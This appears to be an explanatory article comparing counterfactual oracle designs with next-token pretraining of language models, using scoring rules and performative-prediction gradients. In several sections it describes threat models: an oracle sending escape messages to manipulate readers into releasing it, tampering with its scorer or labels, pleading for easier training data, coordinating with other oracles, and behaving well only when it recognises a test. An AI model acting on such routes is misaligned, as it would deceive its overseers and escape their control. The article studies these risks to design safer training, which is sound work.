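# Pretrained language models as predictors trained without a channel to their evaluators

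## What is an oracle AI, and how is a language model pretrained?

An oracle AI, or oracle for short, is an AI system whose only way of affecting the world is to answer questions. AI safety researchers proposed the design as a way to benefit from a powerful system without letting it act. People would read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, and companies build chatbots and software agents on top of such programs. An oracle whose answers can influence its own score has an incentive to manipulate the people who read them, but a language model gets most of its training on text that existed before the model produced anything.

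### Acting through answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes perfect confinement. The system cannot tamper with its surroundings, and it sends answers to the people outside through a single output line. Those people still read the answers and act on them, since the system would otherwise be useless. A skilled enough oracle could therefore feign goodwill, threaten or bribe them, or give advice whose side effects eventually lead to its release.

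Armstrong and O'Rourke express this worry in a small formal model. The oracle receives a question and picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode, but at least one, labeled *e*, lets the oracle escape its box and carries the highest reward available. An oracle that maximizes reward will therefore pick *e*, whatever the question was. This conclusion follows directly from the model's assumptions, which are deliberately pessimistic. They include unlimited intelligence, a goal of escaping, and the existence of some text that would successfully manipulate its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that nobody knows how easily answers alone can manipulate people.

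The problem does not depend on escape, or on great intelligence. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, a rush of depositors to withdraw their money. The depositors read the newspaper. If it prints a high probability, more of them go to the bank, and a run becomes more likely. In their formula, printing a probability *p* makes the true probability

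*p* − 1.5 (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Under this formula, three forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%) equal the true probability, because the bracketed product is zero at each of them.

Now suppose that the newspaper grades its AI with the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 90% scores about −0.11 if the run happens and −2.30 if it does not; the best possible score is zero. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities. This guarantee assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy stated this condition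 explicitly in a 1956 paper.

The newspaper's AI breaks the condition, which changes its expected scores. Printing 10% is accurate and scores −0.33 on average. Printing 97% pushes the true probability up to about 94%, so the forecast is three percentage points too high, but it scores −0.25 on average, close to the best that any forecast can get. The AI scores better by helping to cause a run than by correctly forecasting a calm month, because it is easier to score well on a near-certain outcome than on an uncertain one. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reached the same general result for yes-or-no forecasts, finding that proper scoring rules can give an expert a reason to manipulate the world.

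An evaluator is whatever scores a system's output during training, whether a formula, a program, another model or a person. In this example it is the newspaper's scoring formula. A channel is a causal route by which the output can change the score, other than by being more or less accurate. Here the printed forecast affects what depositors do, which affects whether the bank fails, which affects the score. If the newspaper locked each forecast in a drawer until the end of the month, this channel would disappear and the true probability would again be the best one to report. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, builds on the same idea.

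A set-up has a channel if a system could score higher by influencing the people who read its output. A given system may or may not learn to do so.

Economists recognized this problem long before anyone trained a neural network. Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that publishing an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described, and that this undermined economic forecasting altogether. According to the history in *Performative Prediction* (2023), other scholars replied that some forecast will still match the outcome it causes, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. The reply is correct, but it doesn't help the newspaper much, because the bank example has three such forecasts and none of them gets the highest score.

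### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are a single token, but words in other languages are split more often. In one of the book's examples, a 12-word German title becomes 27 tokens. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In another example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for".

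A neural network computes those probabilities through many simple calculations, whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has 405 billion of them. At the start of training, the network's predictions are poor. Next-token pretraining adjusts the parameters until the model assigns high probability to each next token in a fixed body of text, the corpus. Developers take most of the corpus from the web, often from snapshots published by the nonprofit Common Crawl, and add books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code. They remove duplicates and pages they judge to be low-quality or unsafe. The corpus for Llama 3.1 405B contained more than 15 trillion tokens.

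The example below uses invented probabilities to show how a model is scored on the sentence "The bank opened at nine." Each word counts as one token, and so does the full stop. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss is better.

| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability from the model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | bank | 0.01 | 4.61 |
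| The bank | opened | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The bank opened | at | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| The bank opened at | nine | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| The bank opened at nine | . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The average loss is 2.12. Gradient descent, a standard procedure, then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the loss, and moves each one a little in that direction. If the model later gives "nine" a probability of 0.50 in the same place, the loss on that token drops from 1.39 to 0.69 and the average loss drops to 1.98.

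Suppose that in the fourth row the model gave "noon" a probability of 0.30, more than it gave "nine". The training program still computes the loss on "nine", adds "nine" rather than "noon" to the text so far, and has the model predict the next word. Jurafsky and Martin give the usual name for this, teacher forcing. The model receives the correct history at each position, whatever it predicted earlier. Nobody has to label the data, because the next word of the corpus is always the right answer.

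The logarithmic score in the table is, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, the negative of the loss that developers use to train large language models. The same rule therefore applies to the newspaper's AI and the language model, but the newspaper's AI predicts what will happen to a bank whose fate is still undecided, while the language model predicts a sentence that somebody has already written.

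A model needs a good deal of knowledge to predict words with low loss over trillions of tokens. For example, it needs some arithmetic to give high probability to the right word after "The square root of 4 is", and a fact about Virginia Woolf to do the same after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is".

### Who reads the output, and when

Pretraining produces a base model, which is a language model before any further training. A base model continues texts, which is not quite the same as answering people. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example in which somebody asked a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model responded with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is useless as a reply, but it is a reasonable guess about what comes next on a page, since the original request could well appear in a list of similar instructions.

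Developers turn the base model into an assistant or agent through post-training, which today usually combines several methods. In instruction tuning, they continue training with the same token-by-token loss on instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, the model writes two responses to a prompt, a person or another language model picks the better one, and training makes similar responses more probable. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, the model writes out a solution and receives a reward if a program finds the result correct.

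The last stage is deployment, when people type prompts into the finished model and read its responses. The model's parameters do not change during a conversation, so anything it appears to learn from a user is stored only in the text of that conversation and is lost when the conversation ends.

Whether a person reads the model's output depends on the stage. In pretraining, a formula scores the output, and no one needs to read it. The same is true of instruction tuning, where people only write or select the examples beforehand. In preference alignment, a person may read the output and evaluate it. In deployment, possibly millions of people read the output, but their reactions do not adjust the model as they read.

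### Prompts as conditions, and the corpus as a camera

A model that predicts text can also write it. The program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats. A prompt is the text a user supplies to start this process. If the prompt is "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" followed by "A:", then "Charles" is a probable next token, and after "Charles", "Darwin" is even more probable. The corpus contains many lists of questions and answers, so an answer is a likely continuation of a question.

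Prompting a base model is conditioning in the probabilistic sense, because the model predicts what would follow if the given text or data had been observed. In effect, the user asks what usually comes after a text like the prompt. This makes a base model look much like an oracle, although questions have to be written as the beginning of a document.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates what the model predicts with an example from "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a report by Christiano and others. In the example, an AI predicts the footage of a security camera in a vault that holds a diamond. The AI predicts only what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts up a screen that displays it still in place, the footage looks the same as it would have without the theft, and so does the prediction.

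Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a language model's "camera" is the whole procedure that turns the world into a corpus. Things happen, people write about some of them, some of that writing reaches the internet, a crawler copies part of it, and filters remove part of the copy. The remaining text, split into tokens, is what the camera records. To predict it well, a model needs some representation of both the world and the camera, including what people tend to write down and what filters tend to remove. Text collected from the internet also includes what AI systems post there, and could in principle include the output of a malign AI, one that would write to manipulate its readers towards its own ends.

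In this picture, a prompt is evidence that the camera has recorded certain words, and the model's probabilities reflect the states of the world most likely to have produced them. Hubinger and colleagues use the first author as an example. Suppose the prompt is a report that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might treat a return to his family as the likely reason. A model with more information, including that he grew up in the Bay Area, might put more weight on an earthquake. The two models continue the same prompt differently because they fill in the unseen part of the world differently.

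A user can condition a language model only on observations, not directly on facts. Typing "New York Times" above a paragraph is evidence that the newspaper published it, but the model's prediction must also account for other possibilities, such as somebody having written those words at the top of a short story. Even a web address attached to the text would be just another observation, which somebody could have faked.

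It is uncertain how much of this is literally true of existing systems. Developers do train models on a corpus, using the loss and teacher forcing described above, but it is a hypothesis that the resulting network works as a predictor of the world its data comes from. Hubinger and colleagues list this hypothesis beside several others, including that the network is a loose collection of rules of thumb, or an agent that seeks power by deception. They consider the predictor hypothesis plausible for the language models of early 2023, and argue that more capable models will need some model of the wider world because what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings.

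A base model only continues the texts that people give it. During its training, a formula compared its probabilities with words that had already been written. Is a model trained this way an oracle that never had a channel to its evaluator?

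## How does a counterfactual oracle keep its answers from affecting its score?

The counterfactual oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. People still read and use most of its answers, but those answers don't count towards its score.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that changing the scoring rule instead works only in a narrow case. For a yes-or-no question with a known limit on how strongly a forecast can move the outcome, they can construct a rule that brings the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the true probability. However, the rule must penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and this imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

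Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers, such as "yes" and "no". Its operators consider these answers too limited to carry a manipulative message. People read the oracle's answer before the outcome is known, so it can still raise its score by giving an answer that comes true because people read it.

### From the question to the reward

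Suppose an investor wants to know how much profit a company will make next year. Call the profit *F* and the oracle's answer *o*. One run of the system, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an episode, goes as follows.

1. The operators ask the question, and the oracle outputs *o*.
2. A random process determines whether an erasure event, *E*, occurs. The probability is small, perhaps 1%, and the oracle can neither predict nor influence the result.
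3. If there is no erasure, the operators immediately shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only afterwards do they read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the company to report its profit, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.

Erasures give the oracle a reason to be right. Without them, it would always receive zero and shut down before anyone read its answer, so it would have no reason either to manipulate people or to answer correctly. The oracle must answer before the random draw, so it cannot prepare one answer for the automated system and another for human readers.

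The reward is

*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. For a question with a numerical answer, this means a score whose expected value is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. A common choice is minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)².

To find the best answer, write *m* for E(*F* | *E*), the expected profit given that an erasure occurs. Episodes without an erasure contribute nothing, so the expected reward is the probability of erasure multiplied by the expected score in an erasure. With the squared error, that expected score is

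E[−(*F* − *o*)² | *E*] = −Var(*F* | *E*) − (*m* − *o*)².

The variance term measures how uncertain the profit is. Nobody reads the answer in an erasure, so neither this uncertainty nor *m* can depend on *o*. The oracle can therefore improve only the last term, which is zero when *o* = *m* and negative otherwise. Its best answer is E(*F* | *E*), the expected profit if nobody reads the answer. The probability of erasure scales the whole expression, so it doesn't change which answer is best.

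If investors did read the scored answer, both *m* and the variance could change with *o*, and the oracle might gain by making the profit easier to predict. The newspaper's AI gained in this way when it helped cause a bank run.

The argument also holds for other proper scoring rules. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a general formula that turns any strictly convex, differentiable function *g* into one:

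*S*<sub>g</sub>(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*) *g*′(*o*).

The right-hand side is the height at *F* of the tangent to the curve *g* at *o*. Its average over the possible profits is the height of the same tangent at *m*. Because *g* is strictly convex, the tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at *o*, so its height at *m* is greatest when *o* = *m*. Choosing *g*(*o*) = *o*² gives minus the squared error plus *F*², a term that the oracle cannot affect in an erasure.

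Sending an escape message no longer earns the oracle any reward, where an escape message is the output *e* in Armstrong and O'Rourke's earlier model. Without an erasure, the episode ends with zero reward before anyone sees the message. With an erasure, only the automated system receives the message, which it scores as a bad forecast.

The operators can ask several questions in one episode and add up the scores. They can also ask for the most likely value of some quantity and its probability. But the automated system must be able to check the answer to every question when nobody has read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if, in an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the result reaches the automated system.

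This requirement can be expensive. In *Contest*, his 2019 call for good questions to put to an oracle, Armstrong describes a funder who wants to know which research team to support. The funder promises that, if an erasure occurs, it will pick two teams at random, pay both for a year and compare their results. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival. The funder has to keep its promise when an erasure occurs, because otherwise there would be no results to score the oracle's answer against.

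### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a forecast, company number *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*, so the profits run from 25 down to 0. Their oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units that predicted a company's profit from its identity.

A published forecast changes a company's profit because investors and customers react to it. The baseline is the profit the company would have made without a forecast. With a published forecast, the profit is 0.7 times the baseline plus 0.6 times the forecast. The table applies this formula to the company with a baseline of 6.

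| Oracle's forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if the public reads it | Gap between public result and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 6 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 0 |

The network learned only from episodes with erasures, and its mean squared error in those episodes fell to zero. Its error stayed above zero in the other episodes because it kept forecasting the baseline while the public reacted to the forecast. The formula implies that every forecast a perfectly trained oracle publishes is too low by 30% of the baseline, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 if each company comes up equally often.

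A forecast of 10.5 is a self-confirming prediction, or fixed point, meaning it comes true partly because the oracle announced it. If Armstrong and O'Rourke had scored the published forecasts instead, 10.5 would have been the best answer for this company. An oracle could approach 10.5 without planning to, by repeating the last published result as its next forecast. Starting from 6, it would forecast 7.8, then 8.88, then about 9.53, and continue towards 10.5.

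The design removes the counterfactual oracle's reward for influencing people, but its forecast of 6 still raises the profit to 7.8. An investor who reads "6" learns what the profit would have been without the forecast, and has to work out separately what it will be now.

Armstrong's *Predicting perverse donors* gives a reason to prefer a forecast that turns out wrong to one that confirms itself. A donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but asks the recipient to predict the amount before handing it over. The donor then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction. Donations cannot be negative, so the only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. Neither prediction depends on the £1,000,000 that the donor originally meant to give. A counterfactual oracle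 would predict that original amount.

Armstrong admits that such donors are implausible and that in practice most self-confirming predictions probably stay close to what would have happened anyway. He worries more about forecasts that make people change their plans. In one of his examples, the owner of a company that earns $100,000 a year asks an AI to predict next year's profit, and the AI answers "zero". The owner assumes that the AI has foreseen some disaster and closes the company, which makes the forecast correct.

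### From erasures to supervised learning

Armstrong later showed that the design works without a reward. A plain sequence predictor receives a history of observations and predicts the next one. Sometimes the system hides the prediction from everyone and adds a special erasure symbol to the history. The predictor's task is always to give the best prediction for a history that ends in this symbol, even when people will read its output.

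For this to work, the probability of the next observation must not depend on the predictor's output when the symbol is present. In the example above, the predictor would forecast 6 if the history contained the symbol, but the only accurate forecast without it would be 10.5. Comparing the two shows how far publication could move the result, so the predictor can also estimate its own influence.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, described the design in machine learning terms. In supervised learning, a system receives an input, produces an output, and adjusts itself to reduce the distance between its output and the correct answer, called the label. The investor's question is the input, the reported profit is the label, and an erasure means that the current episode is a training example. In all other episodes,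 people use the output and the system learns nothing from what follows.

Dai adds that the oracle's output must not influence the label. People may look at the question to produce a label, but the oracle's answer must stay in protected storage until a program compares it with the label. Next-token pretraining is comparable to this design because it also uses labels that the model's output did not influence.

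The oracle differs from most supervised systems in when and how it gets its training examples. Developers usually collect and label examples, train a system on them, and then put it to use. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* points out two familiar weaknesses of this approach: the examples become outdated, and they may contain accidental patterns that do not hold elsewhere. He proposes that developers keep training the system while people use it, on cases picked at random after the system has responded. If the system cannot predict which cases they will pick, there can be no noticeable difference between the training cases and the rest, so a system that behaves well on the training cases must also behave well on the others.

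Christiano thinks this is more than most applications need, but he values it as a check on extreme cases, where a very capable system might otherwise behave well only when it recognizes a test.

### Objections

Dai thinks Armstrong and O'Rourke are wrong or misleading to call their designs safe. One of the unsolved problems he lists is that an oracle could favor a hostile AI because it predicts that the AI will one day control the oracle's training signal. Most of the debate, however, has been about whether the oracle optimizes only for the current episode.

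Under *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the design, a commenter imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same escape message. Someone would eventually read it and release the oracle, which could then collect as much reward as it liked. Armstrong replied that the reward is episodic and the episode ends before anyone reads the message, so an oracle that maximizes that episode's reward gains nothing from its later release. The commenter asked whether this just assumed that the AI would cooperate. Armstrong answered that the designers choose the reward, so they can define it to cover a single episode and train the oracle in the same way.

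But a trained network may pursue something other than the reward its designers chose, which AI safety researchers call an inner alignment problem. One commenter on Dai's post doubted that a far-sighted oracle would always be a failure of this kind, because the training procedure itself might select for far-sighted models. The commenter gave the example of a procedure that scrambles a model's parameters whenever the model fails an episode and otherwise leaves them alone. Although this procedure uses only the result of the current episode, a model that survives for a long time is likely to be one that secures its own future success. Others replied that gradient descent works differently, since it moves the parameters away from any behavior that raises the loss now in exchange for a lower loss later. The commenter accepted this but still expected the problem with evolutionary methods. Another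 commenter thought that even ordinary training might produce a far-sighted system, if such systems happen to be simpler or easier to find.

The random draw gives some protection against a far-sighted oracle. The oracle would have to write its manipulative message before the draw, and the message would score badly whenever it was erased. Training would therefore discourage such messages, though nobody has shown that this would always be enough to prevent them.

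The automated system is another possible weak point. Dai originally argued that an oracle could not cheat a secure program that only measures the distance between an answer and a label. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that this program runs on a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so securing it is as hard as confining the oracle. Dai partly changed his mind. A model that minimizes the real distance and a model that minimizes the number the program computes behave identically until one of them can tamper. Even the model that minimizes the real distance might try to change the label. The designers would need a model that minimizes its loss while ignoring any influence it has on the label, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

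Having more than one oracle creates another difficulty. Suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle on the company with a baseline of 6, and investors react to whichever forecast they see. Each firm erases 1% of its oracle's answers, independently of the other. When one firm erases an answer, investors will almost certainly still see the other oracle's answer, so each oracle has to predict a profit that the other has influenced. The two forecasts are consistent with each other when both are about 10.4, very close to the self-confirming forecast of 10.5.

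Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, illustrate this problem with OpenAI and DeepMind asking their oracles about semiconductor prices. The firms could solve it by using the same random draw, so that both answers disappear together, but they would have to know about each other and cooperate. Hudson and Treutlein also consider an oracle that predicts a world in which no oracles can exist. They know of no way to train one, because no training episode can take place in such a world, and its forecasts might be of little use in a world that has oracles.

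A single firm can create the same problem by repeating a question after an erasure, so Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid the operators to ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle's prediction could account for people reading the second answer. It would then predict E(*F* | *E*₁), but the operators want E(*F* | *E*₁, *E*₂), the expected value if both answers are erased. Hudson and Treutlein doubt that people would obey this rule, especially since a rephrased question can reveal the same information.

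A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers will be erased too. Armstrong thought this would make the forecasts strange. With an erasure probability of 1%, three erasures in a row happen one time in a million, and the oracle would have to predict how a very frustrated user behaves afterward. He preferred to make erasures rarer and keep the ban on asking again.

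Another commenter raised a possibility that a shared random draw would not remove. An oracle might reason that other oracles think as it does. If it writes an escape message, that is evidence that an earlier oracle did too, and perhaps that the earlier oracle has escaped and will soon release the others. The message would not cause the release, but an oracle might still write it if it chooses the answer that most strongly indicates a good outcome.

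Rarer erasures also produce fewer training examples. At a rate of 1%, 100,000 questions yield only 1,000 examples, and none can be used until its outcome is known. Raising the rate produces more examples but withholds more of the answers the operators wanted. Hudson and Treutlein consider the procedure expensive and slow for these reasons. Christiano is more optimistic. He expects a sophisticated system that also learns from unlabeled data to need roughly as much data as one that uses no labels, so a shortage of labels would not rule the method out.

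Developers could also train the oracle first on records of past events, whose outcomes no forecast can now change, and use erasures only to keep it up to date. Hudson and Treutlein caution that the two kinds of training may not produce the same system. Unlike historical records, erasures give the oracle practice at ignoring its influence on events, because an erasure can hide a forecast that would have changed the outcome if people had read it.

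## Does next-token pretraining leave out the same channel?

Pretraining resembles training an oracle on historical records, because no prediction can change the text that determines its score. In *Training goals for large language models* (2022), Johannes Treutlein compares pretraining with Armstrong and O'Rourke's design. He writes that a counterfactual oracle for language would predict text without considering how its predictions affect that text. He considers training on existing text, the method used for GPT-3, compatible with learning such a system, but he excludes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards text for the evaluations it gets.

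Training on existing text gives a model no reason to consider its own influence, but it doesn't rule this out, because a model that did consider its influence could have the same loss on the corpus.

### Condition by condition

| | Counterfactual oracle | Next-token pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Who scores the output? | An automated system | A formula, the loss |
| When do people read the output? | Only in episodes that earn no reward | Normally not until training has ended |
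| Can the target depend on the output? | Not in an erasure, because the answer stays hidden | No, because somebody has already written the text |
| What is the best answer? | The expected outcome if nobody reads the answer | The frequency with which each token comes next in such texts |
| Which cases count towards the score? | A random sample of users' questions, drawn after the oracle answers | A corpus that developers choose before training |

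A commenter in the forum thread *Can't we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?* reduced the counterfactual oracle to the rule in the third row, that model output must not causally influence training labels. The oracle's operators have to keep a scored answer secret because the outcome it predicts, such as next year's profit, is still undecided. Pretraining doesn't need secrecy because the corpus is already written. If an engineer showed a bank's staff the model's probabilities for the word after "The bank opened at", the next word in the corpus would still be "nine".

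Pretraining is also much cheaper than waiting for erasures, since every token in the corpus supplies a scored prediction.

Tom Everitt and colleagues drew causal diagrams of the counterfactual oracle in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) and concluded that whenever the oracle has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability. The oracle alternates between scored and unscored episodes, whereas a base model switches only once, when pretraining and its scoring have ended and people begin to read the model's output in deployment.

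### Log loss rewards accurate probabilities

Removing the channel is useful only if the accurate answer then scores best, so Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule. The next-token pretraining loss is the negative of the logarithmic score, which is proper.

Consider every place where a certain text occurs in the data. Let *p*(*w*) be the share of those places in which token *w* comes next, and let *q*(*w*) be the probability that the model gives to *w*. The average loss is

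−Σ *p*(*w*) ln *q*(*w*) = −Σ *p*(*w*) ln *p*(*w*) + Σ *p*(*w*) ln [*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*)],

where each sum runs over the possible next tokens. The first sum on the right is the entropy of *p*, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which is the extra loss from predicting *q* when the actual frequencies are *p*.

The divergence cannot be negative. For any positive number *x*, ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, with equality only when *x* = 1. Substituting *q*(*w*)/*p*(*w*) for *x*, multiplying by *p*(*w*) and summing over *w* shows that the sum of *p*(*w*) ln [*q*(*w*)/*p*(*w*)] is at most zero. The divergence is minus this sum, so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only when *q* equals *p*.

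Suppose "nine" follows "The bank opened at" in 60% of cases and "noon" in the other 40%. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.673. With 0.5 and 0.5 its loss would be 0.693, and with 0.8 and 0.2 it would be 0.778.

Most long passages occur only once in a corpus, so in practice *p* describes a hypothetical larger body of similar text. The model has to estimate *p* from related passages. Treutlein expects the loss to favor a model that matches this distribution as closely as its memory and computing power allow.

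The newspaper's AI also used the logarithmic score, but it could change *p*. Printing 97% instead of 10% reduced the entropy from 0.33 to 0.24, while the slight error in the forecast added only about 0.015 in divergence. A language model's predictions during pretraining don't change the entropy of the text, so the model can lower its loss only by bringing *q* closer to *p*.

### The gradient with and without a channel

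The same difference appears in the gradient, the quantity that training uses to adjust a model's parameters. *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and three co-authors, provides the framework for this. It defines a distribution map, which takes a model's parameters, written θ, and gives the distribution of data that would result from deploying that model.

Let *z* be one piece of data, such as a document, and let *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*z*) be its probability under this map. This is the probability that the world produces the document when people use the model. The model's own prediction enters separately, through the loss ℓ(*z*; θ). The expected loss is

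*L*(θ) = Σ *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*z*) ℓ(*z*; θ),

summed over all possible documents.

The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter increases. Gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Since θ appears in both factors of the sum, the product rule from calculus gives

∇*L*(θ) = Σ *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*z*) ∇ℓ(*z*; θ) + Σ ℓ(*z*; θ) ∇*p*<sub>θ</sub>(*z*).

The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*z*) = ∇*p*<sub>θ</sub>(*z*)/*p*<sub>θ</sub>(*z*), so both sums can be written as averages over the data, with E for the average:

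∇*L*(θ) = E[∇ℓ(*z*; θ)] + E[ℓ(*z*; θ) ∇log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*z*)].

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, derive a slightly more detailed version of this formula. Following the first term improves the model's predictions of the data as they are, while following the second changes the data, making high-loss documents rarer and low-loss ones more common. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in a 2023 survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call these two ways of lowering the loss "learning" and "steering".

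The steering term represents the channel mathematically. With a fixed corpus, *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*z*) is the same for every θ, so ∇log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*z*) is zero and the term disappears. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that machine learning has traditionally assumed data that no model's predictions can affect. That assumption holds for text that has already been written, though not for traffic when drivers follow the forecast.

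Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the effect with two types of biased coin. For one type, the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ. Here μ is the coin's own bias, and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the coin. The other type is the same with heads and tails exchanged. The loss is the squared error. The table uses μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1.

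| θ | Forecast | True probability | Learning term | Steering term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 70.0% | 72.0% | −0.040 | −0.040 | −0.080 |
| 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0 | −0.044 | −0.044 |
| 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.050 | −0.050 | 0 |

A negative sum means raising θ lowers the loss. A model that follows both terms therefore stops at 75%, which is 2.5 percentage points above the true probability at that forecast. It overstates the probability because a more extreme forecast makes the coin easier to predict. A model that follows only the learning term stops at 72.2%, where the prediction is self-confirming. If ε is zero, the steering term is zero everywhere, and both models stop at 70%, the coin's own bias.

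### What ordinary training leaves out

Ordinary gradient descent calculates only the learning term, even when the data respond to the model. To include steering, Izzo and colleagues had to design a separate algorithm, which deploys several versions of a model in turn and estimates how the data shift between them. But *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) reports that one standard estimator becomes less reliable as the model's effect on the data grows.

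Pretraining on a fixed corpus therefore has no channel, and even if it had one, its algorithm would not calculate the steering term. The distinction between the channel and the algorithm matters when developers retrain models on data that earlier versions influenced, because the channel then opens even though the algorithm may stay the same.

In *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions* (2019), Steven Byrnes calls an environment interactive if a system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states. Next-token pretraining is a form of self-supervised learning, which trains a system to predict hidden parts of its data. It is not interactive by Byrnes's definition, because developers have already downloaded the documents and present them in a fixed order regardless of the model's guesses. In a companion post, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes proposed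 that systems trained this way could become safe oracles under certain constraints.

In his example of an interactive environment, a researcher asks a system to name a promising material for solar cells, then trains it on journal articles about that material. Suppose articles about pyrite are confusing and articles about hematite are clear. The expected loss is then lower if the system names hematite, even if pyrite makes the better solar cell. In the formula, *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*z*) now depends on θ, and the steering term pushes the system toward naming hematite.

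A commenter replied that gradient descent would not produce this behavior, an objection others had raised about far-sighted oracles. If a system predicts that the EU will pass a law about potatoes and the text says "corn", the update makes "corn" more likely, even if "potatoes" would have made the later text easier to predict. Byrnes agreed that training would not reward manipulation as such, but thought manipulation could arise as a side effect. A good predictor has to consider where a passage is heading, because even the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. Such a system might mistakenly lower its probability for "pyrite" because it expects the text that would follow to be confusing.

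The commenter's point is strong for current methods, because the update depends on the text that actually arrived. Byrnes's argument requires the model to make a particular reasoning error, and he offered no experiment showing that language models make it.

A corpus could also change during training. Byrnes imagines a system outputting a plea for help that persuades someone watching its predictions to feed it easier data. Treutlein mentions a text that hacks the training process and makes all later examples predictable. In ordinary pretraining, however, the model outputs a set of probabilities at each position, and a program turns them into a loss. A plea would first have to reach someone, perhaps an engineer who samples text from the half-trained model and changes the remaining data in response. Byrnes thinks that making such routes hard for a system to find by accident is a tractable cybersecurity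 problem.

### Where the likeness fails

The automated system in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design checks a forecast against the profit that the company actually reported, whereas pretraining checks a prediction against what somebody wrote, which may be false. The pretraining loss is a proper scoring rule for predictions about text. If a popular false claim follows a certain opening in 70 out of 100 documents and the correct claim follows it in the other 30, a model minimizes its loss by giving the false claim a probability of 0.7, even if it has learned enough from the rest of the corpus to identify the error.

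Treutlein sees an advantage here, because a distribution over text is easier to specify than a truthful and helpful answer, and a system rewarded for accurate answers might fill them with irrelevant details that are easy to predict. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worry more about what the text contains, arguing that a model trained to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. They propose combining consequence-invariant training, in which updates depend only on fixed data and a prior, with records that separate established facts from claims people have made.

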